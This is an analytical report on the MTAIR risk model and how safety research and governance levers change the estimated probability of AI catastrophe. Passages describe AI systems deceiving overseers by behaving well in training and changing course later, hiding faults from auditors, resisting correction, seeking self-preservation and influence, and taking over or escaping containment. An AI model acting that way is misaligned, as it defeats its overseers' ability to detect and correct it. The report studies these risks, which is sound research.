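IDA is now less prominent as a separate programme. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025*, by a postdoctoral researcher at CHAI, lists iterated amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling under scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems whose outputs people cannot easily evaluate. A funder today is therefore more likely to consider a scalable oversight grant than an IDA grant, and the old module covers only part of that field.

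*Expert Survey* (2025) recommends that funders back tools for scalable oversight within two years, as part of a group of projects costing less than $10 million, because the experts surveyed saw high promise and too little funding relative to the risk. Of the 53 respondents, 52 rated at least one research direction as both important and tractable. Such ratings can help a funder choose a field, but they do not measure how much sooner the research would finish with a larger budget, which *Investment effect* requires.

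The idea of a race is also still current. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) came out of a meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026 to encourage investment in safety research so that it keeps pace with AI capabilities.

Work on the theory of agents continued outside MIRI's original programme. Comments on *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* refer to an entry for "Altair agent foundations". Agent foundations is the wider field that includes HRAD. The entry shows that some work was under way, but not whether the dispute over its value had changed.

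Transparency research has partly changed its aims. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a broad survey whose compilers spent only about two hours on each entry, includes an approach called pragmatic interpretability. As the review describes it, researchers use lightweight tools to tackle specific problems, such as detecting hidden goals, rather than trying to reverse-engineer a system completely. This approach may avoid some of the difficulty in the team's first crux, because a tool can be useful without fully explaining the system. It would still not fit a separate path in the diagram, since a tool that detects hidden goals could help with systems trained by many different methods.

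## How did research success change the probability of catastrophe?

In the model, successful safety research reduced the risk of catastrophe by making *Misaligned HLMI* less likely. IDA did this mainly by making HLMI easier to correct after it arrived, while foundational research and a synthesised utility function could align it before it arrived. None of these approaches prevented catastrophes caused by people's own aims or by competition between people. Each step in the model passes on only part of the effect, so a grant that greatly speeds up IDA research may lower the risk by less than one percentage point.

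### The three conditions for misaligned HLMI

Besides correction and prior alignment, the team named a third way to avoid misaligned HLMI, which is never to build HLMI at all. Any one of these is enough, so *Misaligned HLMI* is true only when all three fail:

Misaligned HLMI = HLMI arises AND correction fails AND prior alignment fails

Researchers disagreed most about the second and third conditions. The team had the impression that most people in AI safety thought alignment ahead of time was necessary, while some mainstream AI researchers and some people in AI safety thought correction could be enough. This disagreement matters for funding because someone who believes correction would fail even with a corrigible system would give it a failure probability of 1, and IDA, which works through correction, would then not change the result.

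### Correcting HLMI after it arrives

*IDA research successful* feeds into the *Incorrigibility* module, which covers the chance that HLMI resists correction. HLMI might also be corrigible by default, without help from safety research. In either case, the team expected that people could deal with dangerous behaviour as it appeared, as the *Correct course as we go* module requires.

People might still catch and stop dangerous behaviour in an incorrigible system, but their chances depend on whether the system hides it and how much time they have. A system that deceives its overseers, or seeks influence over people, is less likely to show obvious faults.

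The time available to find and fix a fault depends on takeoff. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (Sammy Martin and Daniel Eth, 2021), the part of the series on this subject, defines takeoff speed as how fast the world economy grows once HLMI is a mature technology, and a discontinuity as a very large and sudden jump in AI capabilities. In its summary of existing views, a sceptic expects the economy to take years or longer to double after HLMI, while the economist Robin Hanson expects it to take weeks to months. If people need three months to find and fix a fault, the economy will barely change in that time on the sceptic's view, but may double more than once on Hanson's.

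A second way to correct course is for AI systems at or near the level of HLMI to make faster progress on safety than on capabilities. The team thought this more likely if early HLMI imitates people or emulates human brains, or if researchers have already reduced the remaining safety problems to a form that AI can work on. Foundational research and work on a utility function could help researchers do that, so the two agendas contribute to both ways of correcting course.

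EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* describes a similar contest. People need help from AI to keep overseeing more capable AI, and they get that help only while they can catch and fix uncooperative tendencies. If they fall behind, they lose that help, and the loss of control becomes stable. The MTAIR diagram could not represent this feedback loop directly.

Correction is still a current strategy. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes making it a top priority to build and test safeguards that let developers change course if they have built or deployed a misaligned model. It argues that developers can catch and fix misalignment even if they can't solve alignment in general. A user of the MTAIR model who accepted this argument would give correction a fairly good chance of working even without a breakthrough in IDA.

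### Inner misalignment and deception

Success in IDA does not guarantee corrigible HLMI, because *Incorrigibility* also takes an input from the module on mesa-optimisation. Ben Cottier's *Modeling Risks From Learned Optimization* (2021) explains that module with the example of an algorithm that learns to find the shortest path through a maze. In every training maze, all the doors are red, including the exit. The algorithm may learn to look for the next red door instead of the exit, in which case it would search a new maze efficiently for the wrong thing.

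An inner alignment failure in HLMI requires four conditions:

1. HLMI contains a mesa-optimiser, a learned algorithm that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective.
2. The mesa-optimiser behaves as intended in training, but its objective leads it astray in other settings.
3. The mismatch is serious enough to make HLMI unsafe.
4. The people in charge fail to stop deployment.

Deception makes the last condition more likely. Cottier compared a deceptive system to an employee on trial who works hard to get a permanent job and then does the minimum needed to keep it. The system performs well in training to avoid being modified, and changes its behaviour when it works out that training has ended. A corrigible system can look the same during training, but it is more like an employee who wants to do whatever the company wants, is unsure what that is, and keeps learning from successful colleagues.

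The module represented some safety research as changing another quantity by some factor, rather than as succeeding or failing like IDA. For example, training might produce a system that directly values what its developers want, or one that only has an accurate picture of what they want. The second kind can be deceptive. Research on making objectives robust reduced the relative ease of getting the second kind by a constant factor. Another factor represented research on "myopic" systems, which care only about the current round of training and so have no reason to deceive now for a later gain. This format can represent partial progress, which the IDA module could not.

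A factor can also represent harm. Cottier allowed for the possibility that transparency research increases the chance of missing an unsafe system.

### Aligning HLMI ahead of time

The module *HLMI aligned ahead of time* covers research that aims to align HLMI on the first try, mainly forms of ambitious value learning, which try to give a system an adequate account of human values before anyone depends on it. The module contains foundational research and a synthesised utility function, and the team called it a simplistic version of the idea.

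This route does not rely on people noticing bad behaviour after HLMI arrives. If the research succeeds, people have less to get wrong during a fast takeoff, and a system with the right values has no bad intentions to hide. But the research has to finish before HLMI appears, or before an earlier point of no return, so this route could still fail if the timeline is short. It could also fail because of inner misalignment, since a correct statement of human values does not help if training produces a system that pursues something else.

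### The funding example continued

In the earlier example, extra funding raised the chance that IDA succeeds from 0.102 to 0.144. The next steps need four more numbers, again invented:

- The probability that HLMI arises is 0.9.
- The probability that prior alignment fails is 0.9.
- The probability that HLMI is corrigible by default is 0.3.
- The probability that correction fails is 0.2 if HLMI is corrigible and 0.7 if it is not.

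The simplifying assumptions are that successful IDA always makes HLMI corrigible and that IDA's success is independent of whether HLMI is corrigible by default. HLMI is then incorrigible only if it is not corrigible by default and IDA fails.

| Step | Current funding | More funding |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI incorrigible | 0.7 × 0.898 = 0.6286 | 0.7 × 0.856 = 0.5992 |
| HLMI corrigible | 1 − 0.6286 = 0.3714 | 1 − 0.5992 = 0.4008 |
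| Correction fails | 0.3714 × 0.2 + 0.6286 × 0.7 = 0.5143 | 0.4008 × 0.2 + 0.5992 × 0.7 = 0.4996 |
| Misaligned HLMI | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5143 = 0.417 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4996 = 0.405 |

The 4.2-point gain in IDA's chance of success lowers the chance of misaligned HLMI by about 1.2 points. HLMI would have been corrigible anyway in 30 per cent of cases, which reduces the gain to 2.9 points. Corrigibility doesn't guarantee that correction succeeds, and correction can also succeed without it, so the gain halves to 1.5 points. The final drop to about 1.2 points comes from cases in which nobody builds HLMI or researchers align it ahead of time.

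Inner misalignment would reduce the gain further. If it made half of the systems built with a successful IDA method incorrigible, the grant would lower the chance of misaligned HLMI by only 0.6 percentage points.

The same 4.2-point increase reduces the risk more if it applies to prior alignment. If a grant lowered the chance that prior alignment fails from 0.9 to 0.858, misaligned HLMI would become 1.9 points less likely. In this example, successful prior alignment always prevents misalignment, whereas a corrigible system still goes uncorrected a fifth of the time.

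A fast takeoff changes this comparison, but its effect on IDA depends on whether people can still correct a corrigible system quickly. The team describes time pressure as mainly affecting incorrigible systems. The second row of this table is based on that description, and the third adds the assumption that a fast takeoff also makes corrigible systems harder to correct.

| Chance that correction fails (corrigible / incorrigible) | Misaligned HLMI, current funding | Reduction from the IDA grant | Reduction from the same gain in prior alignment |
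|---|---|---|---|
| Original example: 0.2 / 0.7 | 41.7% | 1.2 points | 1.9 points |
| Fast takeoff, corrigible systems unaffected: 0.2 / 0.95 | 54.4% | 1.8 points | 2.5 points |
| Fast takeoff, both affected: 0.65 / 0.95 | 67.9% | 0.7 points | 3.2 points |

In both fast cases the world is more dangerous and work on prior alignment is more valuable. IDA also becomes more valuable if corrigibility is a reliable protection in a fast takeoff, but less valuable if it isn't. A funder who expects a fast takeoff would therefore need to judge whether corrigibility is reliable before choosing between the two agendas.

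The assumption of independence also makes the result look slightly better for the funder. Foundational research contributes to both routes, so if it fails, both are more likely to fail together. Multiplying their probabilities of failure would then understate the chance of misaligned HLMI.

### Catastrophe through a decisive strategic advantage

In the model, the outcome *Catastrophically Misaligned HLMI* requires the leading project to be misaligned and to gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). A "project" includes the HLMI and any people who direct it, and several projects can form a coalition.

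The team considered three ways that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) could gain a decisive strategic advantage if governments and other governing systems do not prevent it. Several HLMI systems could form a coalition, the first HLMI could take the lead before it has competitors, or one of several systems could pull ahead of the rest. The last two are easier if growth is fast, because a project that starts slightly ahead then gains a large advantage before others catch up.

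Nobody knows how large the advantage would have to be. The team used the world economy to set an upper bound, assuming that a project producing more than half of the world's output would have taken over without needing to attack or manipulate anyone. For example, if the rest of the world hardly grew, a project producing a thousandth as much would need about ten doublings to overtake it. That would require a lead of about ten months if the project's output doubled every month, or ten years if it doubled every year.

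A much smaller advantage might be enough to take control. The team pointed out that Hitler took control of Germany mostly by manipulating its political system, without owning half of its economy. If HLMI could manipulate people on that scale, a project's economic size would be a poor guide to whether it could take over. Otherwise, the project might need direct control over a large share of the world's resources.

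The project must also choose to use its advantage. It may do so because its HLMI seeks influence for its own purposes, or because the HLMI does what the project's members want and they direct it to seek a DSA. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, sufficiently capable and rational agents with very different goals will tend to seek resources, self-preservation and influence, because these help with almost any goal. Whether the thesis applies to HLMI depends on how far HLMI resembles an agent that maximises a utility function, and the team had not finished its module on that question.

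The second condition, that the project is misaligned, can hold because the HLMI itself is misaligned or because it follows instructions from people whose aims would lead to an existential catastrophe. The team called the latter existential misuse. Technical safety research doesn't prevent it, since the system is doing what its operators intend.

Research on corrigibility may affect how likely a DSA is, as well as whether the project that gains one is aligned. Martin and Eth suggested that an incorrigible HLMI might be more willing to eliminate weaker competitors, which would concentrate power in fewer systems. If so, successful IDA research would have a second benefit that the calculation above leaves out.

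### Loss of control without a single winner

The team modelled three versions of *Loss of Control*, the outcome in which nobody gains a DSA:

| Scenario | What happens | Needs misaligned HLMI? | Needs a society dependent on AI? | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Slow-rolling Catastrophe* | Many HLMI systems pursue imperfect stand-ins for what people want, until civilisation is permanently off course | Yes | Probably | The stand-ins differ enough from people's real aims to threaten humanity's future |
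| *Correlated Automation Failure* | Many misaligned systems seek influence and together take power from people | Yes | Probably | HLMI seeks influence |
| *Extreme Moloch* | HLMI helps people get what they want, but competition between them destroys most of what they value | No | No | Competition is extreme enough to do this |

The first two scenarios come from Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like*. In the first part, machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure, which may not be what they want. For example, a company could use AI to raise its customer satisfaction scores while its customers became worse off. In the second part, training favours patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence, and these eventually cause a sudden breakdown. Christiano thought failure would probably not look like a sudden takeover by one powerful system.

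The team added dependence on AI as a condition because people who do not depend on these systems might be able to switch them off or recover after a collapse. Strong incentives to take people out of decisions would make dependence more likely, as would rapid economic growth from HLMI.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective, defined by outcomes, provably causes a catastrophe. Simple or random behaviour is safe under these conditions, so the danger comes from the system's competence. The result supports a high probability that imperfect stand-ins would lead to catastrophe, which is the condition on *Slow-rolling Catastrophe*, but only if the objective stays fixed. Marklund and colleagues also note that most known cases of systems exploiting a flawed objective have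 been benign, and that people can typically change the objective. Whether people could still do this with HLMI is the dispute behind *Correct course as we go*. The paper also shows that limiting capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results. The team's account of these scenarios does not include this lever.

*Extreme Moloch* takes its name from *Meditations on Moloch*, an essay about destructive competition. Better alignment does not prevent it, because two rival groups that each have a perfectly obedient HLMI may still spend more and more of their resources on staying ahead of each other, even though both would prefer to stop.

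### How much risk alignment success leaves

A few more invented numbers illustrate how much these outcomes matter to a funder. When HLMI arises, it leads to a DSA in 30 per cent of cases, whether or not it is misaligned. If a project gains a DSA with technically aligned HLMI, its members have a 10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Without a DSA, misaligned HLMI leads to one of the first two loss-of-control scenarios half of the time, and *Extreme Moloch* follows in 5 per cent of cases regardless of alignment.

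| Outcome | Current funding | More funding |
|---|---|---|
| DSA with misaligned HLMI | 12.50% | 12.14% |
| DSA with aligned HLMI and misuse | 1.45% | 1.49% |
| *Slow-rolling Catastrophe* or *Correlated Automation Failure* | 14.58% | 14.16% |
| *Extreme Moloch* | 3.15% | 3.15% |
| At least one of these | 30.95% | 30.23% |

The last row is slightly less than the sum of the others because *Extreme Moloch* can occur in the same world as another loss of control. The grant raised the chance that IDA succeeds before HLMI arrives by 14 points, and it lowers the total risk by about 0.7 points. This could still be an excellent use of money if the grant is small, but a funder who looked only at the research module would have overestimated the grant's effect on risk about twentyfold.

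Misuse becomes slightly more likely with more funding, because a few more projects have HLMI that does what they ask. If half of the projects with a DSA would misuse HLMI, instead of a tenth, the grant would lower the total risk by less than 0.6 percentage points. Even if researchers eliminated technical misalignment, a risk of 5.85 per cent would remain, with 2.70 per cent from misuse and 3.15 per cent from *Extreme Moloch*. Only levers that act on the people who control HLMI, or on the competition between them, could reduce this remaining risk.

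### Limits that the team acknowledged

The team listed several faults in the logic of the loss-of-control outcomes, including that it was too binary. Outcomes should differ by degree, and a cause should often make an effect more likely without guaranteeing it. For instance, people might keep control of some institutions and lose control of others. The diagram would have to classify such a world as a loss of control or not, so a lever that preserved a little more human influence might show no benefit.

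The model also leaves out the possibility of recovering from a temporary loss of control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists several points at which a dangerous process can stop: a system's permissions may constrain it, developers may never deploy a dangerous capability, and people may contain a serious failure. Even a widespread catastrophe may leave enough people, knowledge and infrastructure for civilisation to recover. If recovery is possible, the model overstates the risk of permanent loss. It also cannot represent policy levers that make recovery easier, such as keeping essential services able to run without AI.

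Third, the model omitted a world with both aligned and misaligned HLMI systems. This may be the most likely result of partly successful research, particularly if developers use different methods. The aligned systems might help people contain the others, or a few misaligned systems might be enough to cause a catastrophe. A single *Misaligned HLMI* node can't distinguish these cases, so the model could not estimate the value of a safety method that only some developers adopt.

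The team attributed some of these faults to the state of the field, where ideas about catastrophes without a single dominant AI were changing quickly and researchers disagreed on how to distinguish the types. They planned to develop this part of the model further, and meanwhile referred readers to newer work that separated takeover scenarios by the speed of the change, the number of AI systems involved and the goals those systems pursue.

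## Where did governance enter the model?

Governance entered the MTAIR model mainly as conditions for users to estimate, such as how likely governments were to stop a leading project or whether companies would race. The team described no options for a government to choose between. None of the eight posts Manheim lists is about governance, and the abstract of *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* mentions safety research but no laws, treaties or regulators. The relevant nodes are spread across the parts on hardware, takeoff and failure modes.

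### Governing systems

The most direct governance condition is that a leading project can gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) only if "governing systems" fail to stop it from amassing that much power on its own. The team counted state governments, institutions, laws and norms as governing systems, as well as AI systems, including rival HLMI projects.

Governing systems would count as doing their job if a competition authority broke up the leading company or if a rival laboratory caught up with it, so this one condition covers both law and competition. If a user puts the chance of this at 60 per cent, that estimate doesn't separate law from competition, so it can't be used to work out how much a stronger law would add. Rival laboratories also affect *HLMI is distributed*, the module on whether many comparably powerful systems will exist, so a user could easily count their effect twice.

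Preventing a DSA also leaves some of the danger in place, because the model's loss-of-control scenarios occur in worlds where nobody gains one. In the invented example from the previous section, HLMI led to a DSA in 30 per cent of cases. Suppose that stronger institutions halve that figure and change nothing else:

| Outcome | DSA in 30% of cases | DSA in 15% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe after a DSA | 13.9% | 7.0% |
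| Loss of control without a DSA | 17.0% | 20.6% |
| Total | 30.9% | 27.6% |

About half of the benefit disappears because some worlds that avoid a DSA still end in loss of control by another route. The remaining 3.3 points are still more than four times the effect of the research grant in the same example. The comparison ignores cost, and halving the chance of a DSA may be far harder than funding research. But a model with only research levers would not show a funder this option.

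### The race to HLMI

The team's posts on timelines and takeoff describe how the *Race to HLMI* module affects the rest of the model, but not what would make a race more or less likely.

Government projects and races between companies affect how much money an AI project could spend in the model. The model sets a project's potential budget in 2021 at the cost of the most expensive AI project up to then. The budget may follow the recent steep trend for some years, and then it grows with the world economy. If companies race, it instead rises to about the same share of world output as technology firms' research budgets. If a government runs a large project, it rises to about 1 per cent of the richest country's output, in line with the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project. For a country that produces $30 trillion a year, that would be $300 billion. The team thought a government project was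 particularly likely if major governments were racing.

A larger budget lets a project afford enough computing power sooner. If the price of computation halves every two years (an invented rate), a tenfold increase in budget has the same effect as 6.6 years of falling prices. A race also speeds up algorithmic improvements, which reduce the computing power HLMI would need. Neither effect is certain to bring HLMI sooner, because the deep learning route also needs suitable training data. If the data arrive last, extra money for hardware won't change the date.

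A race also affects how many projects end up with HLMI. According to *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, it may encourage competitors to keep their innovations secret, and it probably makes leading projects more likely to eliminate or absorb the ones behind. Both would leave fewer projects with HLMI. In this model, a policy that eased the race could therefore help both by giving safety researchers more time and by making a single dominant project less likely. Users would have to estimate outside the model how much a treaty or a joint research programme would ease the race.

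In a real race, each side spends more because the other does. The diagram allowed no loops, so the model cannot generate this escalation, and the user has to supply the race as an input.

The model includes legal obstacles to building HLMI on one technical route, whole brain emulation, which would run a detailed model of a human brain on a computer. The module for this route has a node for overcoming legal and social barriers. The team added it because many people find brain emulation ethically fraught or disturbing, which makes funding less likely even if the technology works. The team mentions no such node in its accounts of the other routes, including current deep learning.

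### Keeping people in the loop

Other conditions concern how much control people choose to hand over. *Incentive for humans being out of the loop* represents the pressure to let AI systems act without human involvement. A stronger incentive makes dependence on AI more likely, along with *Slow-rolling Catastrophe* and *Correlated Automation Failure*.

A law could change this incentive, for instance by requiring a doctor to approve every prescription that an AI system writes. Suppose such laws lower the chance of dependence from 80 to 60 per cent. If dependence is strictly necessary for the two scenarios and their other conditions stay the same, both become a quarter less likely. The laws would not affect *Extreme Moloch*, which doesn't require dependence. The team's account includes the incentive and the dependence but no law that acts on them.

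Regulation could also slow economic growth after HLMI arrives. In a comment on *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, the team wrote that regulation and slow political processes might significantly lengthen the economy's doubling time or cause periods of stagnation. They added that this part of the model needed much more detail. Slower growth would make dependence less likely and a DSA harder to gain, so the missing detail affects several catastrophe outcomes.

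### The option of never building HLMI

In the model, HLMI may never arrive, for example because growth in computing power levels off. But the team acknowledged that the model did not include the possibility of an agreement never to build HLMI.

Adding a single node for a ban would not be enough. A modeller would need to represent at least:

- who decides, and whether the options include a temporary halt as well as a permanent ban;
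- whether enough governments and companies join, which depends on how intense the race already is;
- whether the members comply, given that some might continue in secret;
- how long the agreement lasts.

To continue the earlier example with more invented numbers, suppose that countries have a 20 per cent chance of reaching an agreement and that an agreement has a 50 per cent chance of holding permanently. HLMI then becomes a tenth less likely to arise, and the chance of misaligned HLMI falls from 41.7 to 37.5 per cent. This calculation counts agreements that break down as having no effect, although they might delay HLMI for years.

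A delay gives safety researchers more time, but hardware may keep improving. When HLMI arrives, it may need far less computing power than is available by then, which is called hardware overhang. The first HLMI could then run very fast or in many copies. The team did not think that overhang alone would cause a sudden jump in capability, because developers might use up the spare hardware gradually. But they expected overhang to make a jump much larger if one happened for another reason.

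A government might also want to postpone its choice until it knows more. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that the leaders of any US government project to build artificial general intelligence keep the option of abandoning rapid development, in case they receive compelling evidence that it could not be safe. Keeping that option requires procedures for pausing the project in an emergency and plans for high-stakes diplomacy with adversaries.

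A small example shows why both matter. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. Building HLMI goes well 80 per cent of the time if alignment is easy and 20 per cent if it is hard. A good outcome scores 100, a catastrophe 0, and a world without HLMI 40.

- Build regardless: 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 20 = 50
- Never build: 40
- Find out first, and build only if alignment is easy: 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 40 = 60

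Never building HLMI is the worst of these policies, but being able to stop adds ten points. If an adversary builds HLMI anyway in the hard case and faces the same odds, the score in that case falls from 40 to 20, which eliminates the ten-point gain. To represent this, MTAIR would have needed a decision node that takes the evidence on alignment as an input, and another node for how adversaries respond.

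### An earlier diagram that drew the options

Five years before the MTAIR posts, Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, had included interventions as decision nodes. They combined an influence diagram with a fault tree, which starts from a bad outcome and works back through the combinations of events that could cause it. In their outcome, an AI system improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people in all respects, gains a DSA and causes a global catastrophe. The diagram shows five options:

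| Option | What it involves | Where it attaches |
|---|---|---|
| Review boards | Assessing research projects, then stopping risky ones, moving their funding or restricting publication | The creation of each type of self-improving AI; the creation of superintelligence without containment |
| Encouraging safety research | Funding, open-source platforms, norms of responsibility | The failure of attempts to give the AI safe goals, before and during takeoff |
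| Enhancing human capabilities | Helping people keep up with AI, for example through brain-computer interfaces | The failure to limit a slow takeoff |
| AI confinement | Building restrictions into the system so that it can barely affect the outside world | The escape of a superintelligence from containment |
| AI enforcement | Using AI systems to stop others from gaining a DSA | The escape of a superintelligence from containment |

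Review boards are the clearest governance option. Barrett and Baum compared them to the US government's review of risky biomedical research, which helps decide whether a project gets federal health funding and what safety procedures it must follow. They drew a separate arrow from the boards to each type of AI because the boards might not work equally well on all of them. An AI system based partly on the human brain could require a large dedicated project, which a board might be able to control. One that emerged from established networks such as the internet would be harder to prevent. Boards could also misjudge a project's risk, miss secret projects, or, without a treaty, lack authority in other countries.

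Barrett and Baum treated each node as either true or false and left probabilities to future work. They also marked two of the logic gates "AND/OR?" because nobody knew which combination of measures would make an AI system's goals safe. The choice of gate can greatly change the estimated risk. Suppose that measures built in before launch and measures taken during takeoff each fail half of the time, independently. The AI then ends up with unsafe goals in 25 per cent of cases if either kind is enough, and in 75 per cent if both are necessary. An analyst would have to settle which gate is right, or give each possibility a probability, before estimating what more safety research would achieve.

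The two models also differ in how they treat AI systems that keep the leading project in check. MTAIR counts them among its governing systems, so a user estimates whether they will succeed. Barrett and Baum call them AI enforcement and treat them as an option someone can choose to pursue. MTAIR's condition is broader in that it also covers containment by the rest of society, which Barrett and Baum did not model as an intervention. They presented their interventions as examples of how to include options, not as a complete list.

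### Three levers from 2026

MTAIR has no node for chip export controls, a developer's pause in training or independent audits required by law. The closest matches below are this report's interpretation of the published descriptions, and neither team proposed them.

| Lever | Closest part of MTAIR | Closest option in Barrett and Baum |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Computing power available to an HLMI project; *Race to HLMI* | None |
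| A developer's pause in training | *Timeline: HLMI by year X* | Review boards, if a board orders the pause |
| Audits required by law | *Correct course as we go*; the condition that people fail to stop deployment | Review boards |

The US Bureau of Industry and Security tightened its chip controls in November 2026. The new rule is meant to stop foreign companies from getting round limits on chip shipments by using chips remotely in a third country (BIS, 2026). According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule can also apply to chips already installed in a data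 centre. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and it also requires licences for many shipments to five further countries, including Singapore and Brazil.

In MTAIR, a control that made chips scarcer everywhere would reduce the computing power available to an HLMI project. The 2026 rule restricts buyers by where they or their parent companies are based, but the team described only one budget and one price of computation, not separate figures for each country. They also did not distinguish between types of processor, so a user could not restrict advanced AI chips alone.

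The effect of export controls on competition is harder to predict. They could slow the leading project's rivals, which would make a DSA more likely. They might calm the race if the leader felt secure, or intensify it if the excluded countries spent more on their own chips. The user would have to choose among these possibilities before entering anything under *Race to HLMI*.

The map better fits a control that the same rule abolished. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule removed an earlier restriction on exporting model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained system behaves. The takeoff part of MTAIR includes how easily projects can imitate each other or trade improvements, and a restriction on weights would affect both.

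A pause in training delays HLMI only if the developer that pauses would have been among the first to build it. Suppose the leading developer would reach HLMI in 2040 and its nearest rival in 2042. If the leader pauses for five years, the rival builds HLMI first, two years later than the leader would have. MTAIR's timeline has no separate dates for different developers, so the user would have to work out the two-year delay and move the timeline by hand. The budget projection doesn't help, because the team left out budget cuts, assuming that spending would recover before HLMI. The delay may also have a drawback. Barrett and Baum noted that building advanced AI earlier leaves less time to make it safe, but could make takeoff slower and easier to contain.

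Audits could help people notice a dangerous system and stop its deployment, but how much they help depends on whether systems deceive auditors and whether a bad result stops deployment. Suppose that 60 per cent of unsafe systems show their faults, and auditors catch 80 per cent of these. The rest hide their faults, and auditors catch only 20 per cent of them. Auditors then catch 56 per cent of all unsafe systems. If a bad result stops deployment only half the time, audits prevent 28 per cent of unsafe deployments.

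A law that let a regulator block a system after a failed audit would raise that last figure. Barrett and Baum's review boards evaluate projects and can also forbid them. In MTAIR, evaluation would belong with correction and the power to block would belong with governing systems, so one law covering both would need arrows to two separate parts of the diagram.

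## What did the diagram lack for comparing policies?

To compare policies, a user would have needed arrows that stand for causes, a list of options, and the cost and effect of each. The published MTAIR diagram had some of this for safety research and very little for governance. The most basic gap was that the team let arrows stand for clues as well as causes, and included causes only where they mattered for the estimate.

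This suits forecasting, because a good clue improves a forecast whether or not it causes the outcome. But *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* also lists planning and decision support among the intended uses. Planners need to know what will happen if someone acts, and a clue can mislead them about that.

### Observing a policy and setting it

In a textbook example, people rarely run a garden sprinkler in the rain. Someone who sees a sprinkler running can infer that the weather is probably dry, but turning the sprinkler on won't stop the rain. The notation for this difference comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. P(rain | sprinkler on) is the chance of rain when someone sees the sprinkler running, while P(rain | do(sprinkler on)) is the chance when someone turns it on regardless of the weather.

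In the same way, P(catastrophe | policy) is the risk in worlds where the policy happens to be in place, and P(catastrophe | do(policy)) is the risk if a decision-maker puts it in place. The two can point in opposite directions. In this invented example, funders spend more on safety when they expect advanced AI soon:

| | Short timelines | Long timelines |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this timeline | 0.5 | 0.5 |
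| Probability that safety funding is high | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Probability of catastrophe with high funding | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Probability of catastrophe with low funding | 0.5 | 0.2 |

High funding lowers the risk by ten percentage points on either timeline. But 80 per cent of the worlds with high funding have short timelines, which are more dangerous, and only 20 per cent of the worlds with low funding do. Observing the policy therefore gives:

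P(catastrophe | policy) = Σ P(timeline | policy) × P(catastrophe | policy, timeline)

- High funding: 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34
- Low funding: 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.26

Funding looks harmful. If a decision-maker sets the funding, the timelines keep their original probabilities:

P(catastrophe | do(policy)) = Σ P(timeline) × P(catastrophe | policy, timeline)

- High funding: 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25
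- Low funding: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35

Setting high funding lowers the risk by ten points, whereas observing it raises the estimate by eight.

The second formula assumes that timelines influence funding. But funding could instead influence timelines, if safety research also speeds up AI in general. In this version, half of all worlds have high funding, and timelines are short in 80 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the rest. Every probability in the example stays the same, including the overall 30 per cent risk of catastrophe. But high funding now makes short timelines more likely, so setting funding high gives a 34 per cent risk, compared with 26 per cent for setting it low, and the grant does harm.

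A forecaster can draw the arrow either way and get the same forecast, but a funder needs to know its direction to decide whether to make the grant, and can't work that out from the probabilities alone.

Analytica calculates only in the direction of the arrows, so a user who fixes a node by hand leaves everything upstream of it unchanged. With an arrow from timelines to funding, fixing funding gives the correct 0.25 and 0.35. But a modeller might have drawn the arrow from funding to timelines because the level of funding is a useful clue about timelines. Fixing funding would then shift the timelines too, and the software would return 0.34 and 0.26 with no warning.

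### What else a comparison needs

Even with causal arrows, a user would need five more things. The right-hand column describes what the team published.

| Requirement | What it involves | In the published model |
|---|---|---|
| Defined options | A list of actions, including doing nothing | *Investment* had no published list of options; most governance levers were background conditions |
| Effect sizes | How much each option changes each quantity it acts on | Places for some of them, such as *Investment effect*, but few estimates |
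| Costs | Money, and whatever else people give up | None described for any lever |
| An objective | A score that ranks the outcomes | Catastrophe outcomes, but no described score that weighs them against benefits |
| A time order | When the choice happens, and what the decision-maker knows by then | Dates for HLMI and for research, but none for a choice |

Costs can change which option is best. Suppose one grant costs $50 million and lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.5 points, while another costs $200 million and lowers it by 1.2 points. Choosing the first leaves $150 million for other uses, so the second is better only if that money would lower the risk by less than 0.7 points elsewhere.

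A user could have compared policies by the probability of catastrophe under each. That might be enough for choosing between two research grants, but it works badly for evaluating a ban or a long pause. If the measure counts only catastrophes caused by HLMI, never building HLMI gets a perfect score, however much good HLMI might have done.

Time order matters because a decision-maker may learn something useful before choosing. In the model, a recognised warning that HLMI is near could speed up safety research. A funder could commit all of its money now or hold some back until a warning comes. To compare these plans, the model would need to specify whether the funder chooses before or after the warning. Dates also help settle which way an arrow should point, since a grant made in 2030 can't have caused a fall in chip prices in 2028.

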